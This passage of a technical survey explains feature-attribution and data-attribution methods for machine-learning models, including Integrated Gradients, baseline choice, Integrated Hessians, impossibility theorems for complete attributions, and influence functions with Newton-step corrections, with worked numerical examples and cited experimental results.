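| Any method with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, the same condition on units, and scores proportional to the features' values whenever the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero |
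| Any method with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, and at least as high a score per unit of change for a feature whose slope is at least as steep everywhere, even across different features and models (ReLU networks need an extra condition) |
| Any method with a baseline, for smooth functions with Taylor series | Division of each polynomial term in proportion to its powers, and scores for Taylor approximations that converge to the scores for the function |

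These results are sound, but they justify IG only to someone who wants an attribution method to meet the listed conditions. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, for example, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider IG's division fair, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

### Choosing a baseline

All these theorems leave the choice of baseline to the user, and changing the baseline can reverse the attribution. Suppose a model recognises a dark bird against a bright sky with the formula f = s(1 − p), where s and p are the brightness of the sky and the bird, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the actual image, s = 1 and p = 0, so f = 1.

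| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for sky | Score for bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey image | ¼ | ⅜ | ⅜ |
| Average of black and white results | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Completeness holds in every row. The black baseline assigns the bird zero attribution because its pixels are already black and do not change along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues also illustrate this problem with a blackbird. But the first two rows both give the exact effect of each replacement. Painting the sky black lowers the output by 1, and painting the bird black does not change it. The user has to decide which replacement to measure.

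Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. The near-zero output lets the attributions describe the output itself, but black and white baselines both meet this condition here, so it can't decide between them. The second condition is needed because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would reflect the alteration.

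In older benchmarks, too, no baseline was best everywhere. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) measured how well IG scores picked out image regions that people had marked, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On ImageNet photographs, an Inception network scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with an average of black and white, and 0.689 with an average of two random baselines. On scans for diabetic eye disease, the order was reversed, with 0.833 for black, 0.824 for black and white, and 0.791 for random. These figures measure agreement with people about where an object is, but a model may use other parts of the image.

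### How many steps to use

The completeness gap is the difference between the summed scores and f(x) − f(b), usually given as a fraction of f(x) − f(b). Exact IG has no gap, so any gap measures the error of the numerical integration. In the saturating ReLU example, the original paper's formula, which takes the gradient at the end of each interval, gives 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25, so the gap falls from 20% to 4%.

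In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* compared evenly spaced points with points chosen by RiemannOpt, measuring the average gap on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the network InceptionV3. It tested both standard IG and Blur IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one.

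| Path and points | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, equal steps | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| IG, chosen points | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, equal steps | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG, chosen points | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

RiemannOpt chooses the points along the path once per model, using 200 images. For IG, it places more of them where the image has about a tenth of its full brightness and first becomes recognisable to the network. On the straight path, choosing the points this way saves almost half the steps when there are few of them, but the saving disappears by 128 steps. On the blur path, 16 chosen points do as well as 64 equally spaced ones.

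Scores can be inaccurate even when the completeness gap is small, because individual errors can cancel. If one pixel's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, these errors add nothing to the gap, so the gap is only a lower bound on the total size of the individual errors. A useful second check is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) did this for a model of the Earth system, with the average climate as the baseline. The scores from four steps correlated well with those from eight, although the completeness gap at four steps still varied significantly. Correlation is unaffected by an error that multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so a few steps may be enough to show the pattern of the scores but not their sizes.

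### Language-model inputs

IG is harder to apply to text because there is nothing halfway between two words. It therefore works on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model, and a token's score is the sum of the attributions to the entries of its vector. The vectors between the two ends of the path generally don't correspond to any token.

The usual baseline is a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues justified it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used this baseline with 50 steps to find which tokens make Microsoft's Phi-3 models classify a prompt as an evaluation. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which predict the next token never learn to treat a zero vector as missing information. The model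 in that paper learns to fill in masked tokens, so it can use the mask token's embedding as a baseline with a learned meaning. The points between this baseline and the input are still blends of the mask and a real token, which a model ordinarily doesn't see in masked training.

Recent studies disagree about whether IG is worth its cost on language models, partly because they measure different things:

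- *GrAInS* (2025) used attribution to select tokens for building steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. It found IG more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy inputs.
- *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looked for the smallest set of reasoning steps that matter, using only five IG steps. In one setting, the set made up 26.1% of the text with IG and 27.8% with a plain gradient. The paper calls the improvement small for a substantially higher cost.
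- *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used a zero baseline and 20 steps. In its example, IG gave too much weight to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The paper concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models because the path leaves the range of familiar inputs. This explanation is plausible, but the example is thin support for such a general conclusion.

Changing one word at a time is one way to keep most of the text realistic. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes Sequential IG, which moves one word from the mask embedding to its actual embedding while the others stay fixed. The word's total score is therefore exactly the difference between the model's output with the word and its output with the mask, which takes two forward passes to compute. Integration is useful only for dividing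 that score among the entries of the embedding.

### Variants of the path and weights

Several methods try to reduce the noise in IG scores, especially on images. Kapishnikov and colleagues' Guided IG changes the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the straight line but gives more weight to gradients where the output is changing quickly. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages IG over baselines drawn from the path itself, which is equivalent to weighting each gradient by t if the draws are uniform. The table includes each method's score for the saturating ReLU example, where the output changes by 1.

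| Method | Sum of the scores | Score in the ReLU example | Computation for m steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | f(x) − f(b) | 1 | m gradients, in parallel |
| Guided IG | f(x) − f(b) | 1 | m gradients, one after another |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | ∫₀¹ g′(t)² dt | 2 | m gradients and about m extra forward passes |
| Path-Sampled IG | f(x) − average output along the path | ¼ | m gradients, in parallel |

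At each step, Guided IG selects the features with the smallest slopes, typically a tenth of those that have not yet reached their actual values, and moves only the selected features towards those values. This is meant to avoid collecting large gradients from irrelevant pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly describes the rule as following the steepest slopes. In theory, Guided IG keeps completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and, for any given model, symmetry. It does not guarantee linearity, because two models and their sum can each have a different path.

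In Kapishnikov and colleagues' 2021 tests, with 200 steps and a black baseline, Guided IG raised the AUC on ImageNet with Inception from 0.655 to 0.712. On the eye scans, it scored only 0.619, compared with 0.833 for IG. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised Guided IG's score to 0.863. Guided IG's completeness is also hard to achieve in practice. *Riemann Sum Optimization* found an average completeness gap of 61% at 128 steps, about nine times the gap for IG.

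Integrated Decision Gradients beat IG and Guided IG on a different kind of benchmark, which deletes or restores pixels in order of their scores and tracks the model's confidence. Walker and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, and it did better than both on all twelve measures. With ResNet-101, the area under the curve for restoring pixels was 0.592, compared with 0.498 for IG and 0.547 for Guided IG. The method first makes 50 forward passes to find where along the path the output changes, then computes 50 gradients concentrated there, so it takes about 1.5 times as much computation as 50-step IG.

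These benchmarks use only the order of the pixels, so they don't test the sizes of the scores, which are unreliable. Walker and colleagues say that the method keeps IG's completeness and linearity when the output never falls along the path. However, the ReLU function meets that condition and gets a score of 2 for a change of 1. Doubling the model's output would quadruple the scores. If the output falls between the baseline and the input, the scores still add up to a positive number.

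For Path-Sampled IG, Kamalov and colleagues prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third of its value under IG, with the same amount of computation. They confirmed this on three simple functions of three variables with artificial noise, not on a trained network. But the method also shrinks the scores. If a feature's slope is constant, its score falls to half, while the noise's standard deviation falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes about 15% larger relative to the score. Halving every IG score would cut the variance further, to a quarter.

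## Checking what a complete attribution shows, and adding terms for pairs of features

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores. With 1,000 features, 999 scores could take any values, and the last could be set to make the total correct. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a complete method can even give a score of zero to the only feature that changed. IG avoids this error, but it can still miss large effects.

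For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output is 0 at both ends of the path, and IG gives each switch a score of 0. These scores correctly sum to the change in output, yet turning off either switch raises the output to 1.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether scores can be used to tell how a model's output changes when a feature changes modestly. They considered two practical tasks. In recourse, someone such as a loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In spurious feature detection, a user wants to know whether the output depends at all on something that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

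Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values with the training data as baselines. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary by some amount δ on either side of its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
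- The possible models include ones that behave in any way under consideration within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose income is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. In model A, the output equals income. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 1.2 as income goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 1 as income reaches 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both models. But raising the applicant's income slightly would increase A's output and decrease B's. If we change A's output at the baseline to 1 but leave it unchanged near the applicant, the score becomes 0. Any score can therefore occur with any behaviour near the input.

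Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that uses attribution scores to decide which of two possible behaviours a model has. The test's sensitivity and specificity are its success rates on the two kinds of model, each measured on the model where the test does worst. If the attribution method is complete and linear, these rates add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

This is a worst-case result, and scores might still be informative about the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using models of the form axⁿ − x, with an input of 1 and the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models, but this also requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from their proposition. With n = 2 and a single baseline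 of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of models.

The theorem also allows some uses of complete scores. In the income example, the score of 1 is the exact effect of replacing the applicant's income with the baseline, though it is a poor guide to the effect of a small raise. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, by contrast, reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the range of changes is small enough.

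*Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. IG satisfies both requirements in the theorem. The description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Experiments and direct queries

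Bilodeau and colleagues tested both tasks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true response. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, as did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

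The recourse test probably makes IG look worse than necessary. It compares IG's raw score with a threshold, and that score is the average gradient multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline. If a feature is below its baseline value, its score is negative even when the output rises steadily with the feature. This may partly explain why IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. Dividing each score by the feature's change would correct the sign in such cases, but the theorem would still apply.

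Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 5% of its range can change the output by 1% or more, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature. The feature must then rise by at least 1% of its range to produce such a change, which is a fifth of the interval. Testing twelve random values from the interval would therefore detect the change with a probability of at least 93%. The required number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and they estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels.

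Direct queries are better for one or two features, but searching thousands of features this way takes a lot of computation. *VARSHAP* (2025) addresses the same problem differently, basing its scores on the variance of the output near the input so that the model's behaviour far from the input does not affect them.

### Integrated Hessians

The example with two switches suggests another repair, which is to report how features act together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, do this by applying IG twice. A feature's IG score, φᵢ(x), is itself a function of the input, so IG can divide that score among all the features. The first step is to differentiate the score with respect to another feature, j:

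∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ α ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The second step is to average this derivative along the path from b to x and multiply by feature j's change. At a fraction β of the way along, feature i has changed by only β(xᵢ − bᵢ), which brings in a factor of β:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

The self term, Γᵢᵢ, follows the same formula with j = i, plus a first-order part that comes from differentiating the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ):

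(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

Completeness carries over from IG. For a fixed i, the terms Γᵢⱼ add up to φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(b), and φᵢ(b) is zero because the input there equals the baseline. Each row of the table of Γ values therefore adds up to that feature's IG score, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(b). A feature's self term, Γᵢᵢ, is its IG score minus its terms with other features. The total for a pair is Γᵢⱼ + Γⱼᵢ, and these two terms are equal.

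For the two switches, each self term is ½ and the pair's total is −1. These values show that each switch raises the output and that the two cancel when both are on. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network, where the Hessian at the input itself was useless because the network was saturated there.

They also compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, was 98.2% confident that it was positive, and Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction. A simpler network was 97.6% confident that it was negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Saturation can make interactions look odd. DistilBERT's confidence that a review was negative barely changed between "a bad movie" (99.81%) and a version with four negative adjectives (99.84%). The adjectives had to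 share almost the same total, so their interactions with one another were positive.

Self and pairwise terms can also add up to the correct total without dividing it correctly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) that Integrated Hessians gives part of a pure interaction to the self terms. In x₁x₂, neither variable has an effect when the other is 0, but each gets a self term of ¼. Their alternative measures single and pairwise effects directly, by switching features from the baseline to their actual values, and uses Integrated Hessians only for what remains among three or more features. The table compares the two methods for the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

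| Function | IG scores | Integrated Hessians: self terms | Integrated Hessians: pair | Direct: single effects | Direct: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | ½, ½ | ¼, ¼ | ½ | 0, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 | 1, 1 | −2 |

Since second derivatives vanish in networks made of ReLUs and linear layers, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). Here β is now a sharpness setting, and SoftPlus approaches ReLU as β grows. The replacement needs no retraining, and a smaller β requires fewer points along the path. But the replacement changes the model, so it helps to check that the smoothed network still gives nearly the same outputs. The direct method works on the original network.

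### The cost for many features

With n features, the table has n² entries, and each point on the path requires n Hessian-vector products (HVPs), one for each feature's change. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were often enough and fewer than 300 were generally enough, with larger models needing more. With 50 points and 500 features, one input requires 25,000 HVPs, compared with 50 gradients for IG. For text, one HVP per token is enough at each point, because it can cover the whole change in that token's embedding.

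Evaluating the double integral on a grid of α and β values can also waste computation, because all the points lie on the same line from b to x. Substituting s = αβ gives a single integral in which the second derivative at s has weight −s ln s. This weight integrates to ¼, which is why Integrated Hessians was a poor correction for patching a single activation.

Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on a five-layer network with 5, 50 and 500 features. Their own method was slower than the others when there were few features, but it scaled better. They estimated that with 500 features, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs, would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs.

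Direct measurement is a stronger alternative to Integrated Hessians. For n features, it needs one forward pass for the baseline, one for each feature and one for each pair, or about n²/2 in total. If a Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as two to three gradients, it takes roughly as long as four to six forward passes, so Integrated Hessians with 50 points takes about as long as 200n to 300n forward passes. The two methods take the same time at around 400 to 600 features. With fewer features, direct measurement is both faster and exact.

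Janizek and colleagues tested their method's accuracy on artificial data with known interactions among five features. When the interactions were products, the rank correlation between true and estimated interactions for individual inputs was 0.991, compared with 0.008 for the Hessian at the input. When the interactions were minimum and maximum functions, the correlation was 0.313, still the highest of any method tested. Part of this shortfall may arise because max(x₁, x₂) also contains effects of each feature alone.

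### When curvature changes an explanation

Integrated Hessians collects curvature along a whole path. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, studied the cheaper option of using the Hessian at the input alone. They explained a classifier's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. In a ReLU network the logits are locally linear in the input, so all the curvature comes from the final softmax and the loss. If p is the list of class probabilities and the columns of W are the gradients of the logits, the Hessian is

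H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Singla and colleagues proved that the Hessian H has approximately one important direction, parallel to the gradient, when there are many classes, the predicted class has a probability close to 1, and the other classes share the rest equally. Adding the curvature term then rescales the explanation without changing its pattern. With two classes, the formula gives this result at any level of confidence, because the gradient and H both depend on the input only through the difference between the two logits.

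Singla and colleagues compared explanations with and without the Hessian for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and scaling both explanations to the same length. The two were nearly identical for confident predictions and differed significantly for unconfident ones. A network with sigmoid units showed a similar trend. They conjectured that the explanation with the Hessian is more faithful at low confidence, but they judged the explanations by eye and did not compare them with the measured effects of removing features.

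Their result applies to the pattern of a heatmap, not to the sizes of effects. Suppose a two-class model starts with a logit difference of 5 in favour of the correct class, which makes it 99.3% confident, and a change to the input lowers the difference to −1. The loss rises by 1.307. The first-order estimate is 0.040, and the curvature term adds 0.120, three times as much, even though it makes no difference to the pattern. Their sum, 0.160, is still far below the actual rise.

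### Testing scores by removing features

The main weakness of testing scores by replacing features is that it creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Covering an object in a photograph with a black square removes the object but also adds four sharp edges, which may affect the model's output.

One way to avoid this is Remove and Retrain, a benchmark that deletes the highest-scoring features from every example, retrains the model and measures how much its performance drops. The retrained model was trained on examples with these deletions, but it is a different model from the original. If two features carry the same information and only one is deleted, the new model can use the other, even if the original relied entirely on the deleted one.

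Removal tests for interactions have another problem, because deleting the highest-scoring pairs mostly tests the features' separate effects. Janizek and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, where every variable is 1. Only x₃ and x₄ interact, but removing them lowers the output by 0.1, while removing x₁ and x₂ lowers it by 2. Janizek and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data and adding noise to the interactions in the labels. A test on a real model has to compare the effect of removing both features with the effects of removing each one alone.

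The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested scores for internal components by replacing the components' values with either values from another prompt or zeros. Gradient-based methods that did well with swapped values did much worse with zeros, so a method's rank on one removal test may not carry over to another.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a module that edits a language model's activations at each token to imitate a change in the prompt. They scored the edits using IG with 16 steps. For each text, they then took the five highest-scoring edits and five random ones, and compared their scores with the measured effects of removing each edit on its own. The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B,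 compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when the size of each edit was used as its score. IG did moderately well, though including the highest-scoring edits alongside random ones makes high correlations easier to get. A perfect match was unlikely because IG changes all the edits together, while the test removes one at a time.

*SPEX* (2025) finds interactions by masking many random combinations of input parts and fitting a small set of interactions to the resulting outputs. On inputs too long for other interaction methods, it was significantly more faithful than scores for single parts on all three datasets tested. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports the improvement as 20%, and says that *ProxySPEX* (2025), which first fits a set of decision trees, is about as faithful with a tenth of the model calls. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX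 found, which a table of pairs can't represent, was among the three sentences that people had marked as relevant.

Additive scores can still be useful for text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts the effects of removing sources from attention weights and ignores interactions between tokens. Its method was competitive with a regression fitted to removals on each example, which needs much more compute. None of these experiments compares plain gradients, IG and pairwise scores on the same removals, so they don't show which of the three best predicts the effects of removals.

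### When to compute pairwise terms

Pairwise terms are unnecessary for finding the effect of removing one feature or one particular group, since a single forward pass measures either exactly. They are useful for predicting many different combinations, or for explaining why separate effects don't add up. The following procedure keeps the cost down:

1. Remove each important feature separately, then remove them all together. If the separate effects add up to roughly the joint effect, stop there. Choose the features by single removals where possible, because IG can give a score of zero to features that matter, as with the two switches.
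2. If there is a large gap, measure every pair among these features. The pair's term is the sum of the two separate drops in output minus the joint drop. For 20 features, this takes 211 forward passes, including the one on the original input.
3. With more than about 500 features and no shortlist, use Integrated Hessians on a smooth model, or a masking method such as SPEX, to find candidate pairs. Then measure the strongest candidates directly.
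4. Subtract the pair terms from the sum of the separate drops, and compare the result with the joint drop. If they still differ, the model has interactions among three or more features.

The study-room formula from Deng and colleagues, 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, shows why the last step matters. Removing the book, desk and lamp separately lowers the score by 5, 2 and 2, a total of 9. Subtracting a term of 2 for each of the three pairs reduces the predicted drop to 3. Removing all three together actually lowers the score by 5, and the missing 2 comes from the interaction among all three objects.

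## Predicting the effect of removing training examples: influence functions and Newton steps

The influence function is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a training example, even though its formula contains an inverse Hessian. The Hessian appears because the curvature of the training loss affects how fast the trained parameters change as an example's weight is reduced.

### Deriving the influence function

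Suppose a model has d parameters, collected in a vector θ, and n training examples. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i and wᵢ its weight. Training finds the parameters θ(w) that minimise the weighted total Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ), and θ̂ is the result when every weight is 1. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s. The derivation has four steps:

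1. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero: Σⱼ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ(w)) = 0.
2. This is true for any weights near 1, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to wᵢ. The weight appears directly, as a multiplier of ∇ℓᵢ, and also indirectly, because θ(w) depends on it. At θ̂ this gives gᵢ + H ∂θ/∂wᵢ = 0, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss and H is the Hessian of the total loss.
3. Solving for the derivative gives ∂θ/∂wᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ.
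4. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated change in the parameters is H⁻¹gᵢ. For an output f(θ), the estimated change is ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹gᵢ.

At θ̂, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing one example leaves a nonzero sum, and the parameters move until the remaining gradients cancel again. They move less when the loss is more sharply curved, and the Hessian H measures this curvature. But H includes the curvature from the removed example, so the influence function overestimates the curvature of the remaining loss.

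The derivation requires H to be invertible, so Koh and Liang assume that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks break this assumption, and *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the accuracy of influence estimates for these networks depends strongly on depth, width and regularisation.

### Updating the Hessian

Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic at the current point and jumping to that quadratic's minimum. To estimate the effect of removing a set of examples T, we can take one such step on the loss of the remaining examples, starting from θ̂. The gradients of all n examples add up to zero there, so the gradient of the remaining loss is minus the sum of the removed gradients. If H₋T is the Hessian of the remaining loss, the estimated change is

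H₋T⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, summed over the examples in T

The influence function uses the same formula with H in place of H₋T. If the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression with squared errors, the Newton step is exact, because the quadratic it fits is the remaining loss.

The Newton step requires a new Hessian for every set of examples removed. As a compromise, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, calculate the Newton step for removing each example on its own, then add up the steps for all the examples in the set. The paper describes this idea as new, but Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, describe the same sum and trace the linear regression version to 2021.

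For linear and logistic regression, the rescaled estimate is easy to get from the influence function. Let xᵢ be the features of example i, and let aᵢ be the second derivative of its loss with respect to the model's score, xᵢ · θ. In logistic regression, aᵢ = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The example contributes aᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ to the Hessian, and its leverage is

hᵢ = aᵢ xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the curvature that the example itself supplies, measured in the direction in which its removal moves the parameters. A standard identity for updating inverse matrices, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives

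H₋ᵢ⁻¹gᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

An influence estimate of 1 therefore becomes 1.1 for an example with leverage 0.1, but 10 for one with leverage 0.9. Without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is d/n. The correction is negligible when a model has far more examples than parameters and large when the two numbers are similar.

### Five numbers

The mean of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 is 2. We can treat this mean as the trained value of θ, the only parameter of a model whose loss on each number y is ½(θ − y)². Each number contributes 1 to the Hessian, so H = 5, and the gradient for each five is 2 − 5 = −3. Removing both fives lowers the mean to 0.

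| Method | Calculation | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | (−3 − 3) ÷ 5 | −1.2 |
| Rescaled influence function | −3 ÷ 4, twice | −1.5 |
| Newton step | (−3 − 3) ÷ 3 | −2 |
| Exact effect | 0 − 2 | −2 |

Each five has a leverage of h = 1/5, so rescaling multiplies its influence by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. This is the right correction for removing either five alone, but it doesn't account for the curvature lost by removing both. Koh and colleagues proved that when k identical examples are removed from the training data of a model of this general kind, the Newton estimate is the influence estimate divided by 1 − kh. Here that gives −1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = −2.

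We can also follow the change as a path. If the weight of both fives falls steadily from 1 to 0, the mean at first falls at a rate of 1.2, but by the end it is falling at a rate of 3.33, because the total weight has dropped from 5 to 3. A Taylor series for the whole change is

−1.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = −2

The influence function keeps only the first term. Adding the curvature term, −0.48, brings the estimate to −1.68. The Newton step sums the entire series, so it can be much more accurate than a second-order expansion in the weights, even though it uses only second derivatives of the loss.

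### Results on real data

When Koh and Liang removed single examples from the training data of a logistic regression model for handwritten digits, the influence function's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. For groups, Koh and colleagues found, as described earlier, that the influence function ranked the effects well but underestimated them. They also tried Newton steps on most of their datasets, which came very close to the exact effects, with somewhat more error on hospital records. Most of the influence function's error therefore came from using the old Hessian. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good, since they had built artificial datasets where the influence function got even the sign of the effect wrong.

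Rubinstein and Hopkins repeated this kind of experiment in 2025 on images, text and sound. For most datasets, they trained a logistic regression model on features from a pretrained network with frozen weights. For the spam dataset, they used word counts as features.

| Task | Features (d) | Training examples (n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sound (ESC-50) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
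| Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Truck or automobile | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Spam or genuine email (Enron) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film review (IMDB) | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five tasks, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, using 40 group sizes for each way of choosing a group. Some groups were random, while others contained similar examples or examples with a large estimated influence. After retraining, they measured the change in test predictions, in test loss and in the loss on the full training set, including the removed examples. The rescaled estimates were nearly always close to the exact effects and to the Newton estimates, while the influence function's estimates were usually too low. The clearest exception was the sound dataset, where the rescaled estimates also had visible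 errors. The paper presents these results as scatter plots, without overall error figures.

They used the film reviews to vary d/n. With many more examples than features, the two additive methods agreed, but as the sample shrank, the influence function became less accurate while the rescaled version stayed accurate. Stronger regularisation on the dog-or-fish task also brought the two methods' estimates closer. A penalty on large parameters adds curvature that remains when examples are removed, so it lowers every example's leverage.

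These results help answer the question Koh and colleagues left open. If all examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates every effect by a similar factor, which preserves the ranking. The ranking can be wrong when leverages differ. On the cat-or-dog task, the factor varied so much between ways of choosing the groups that the influence function ranked the groups incorrectly.

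Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same correction in *Newfluence* and tested it on artificial data. They prove that, for a class of regularised convex models with normally distributed features, the influence function approaches (1 − h) times the exact effect of removing one example as n and d grow together. Their logistic regression experiments used twice as many features as examples. With weak regularisation, the average leverage h was 0.69, so the influence function should recover only about 31% of an effect on average. Its Kendall correlation with the exact effects was still 0.88, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the corrected estimate. With strong regularisation, the average leverage fell to about 0.05, and both methods ranked the examples perfectly. Their version also recalculates the test loss at the shifted parameters, which accounts for curvature in that loss.

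Rubinstein and Hopkins use a practical example to show that the size of an estimated effect can matter as well as its rank. They added a mislabelled test image to the training set, such as an automobile labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the model's score for the same image. The influence function tended to underestimate the damage from these planted examples, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. They do not recommend the method as a general defence against data poisoning.

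### How the errors grow

Older accuracy guarantees for Newton steps assume that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount at every parameter value. Logistic regression doesn't meet this assumption, because its loss flattens as the parameters grow and the predictions approach 0 or 1. Regularisation of strength λ restores a minimum curvature, but the error bounds then contain a factor of 1/λ³. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2026, accepted at ICML), Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that with a typical λ, the old bound grows with the dataset, although the actual error shrinks.

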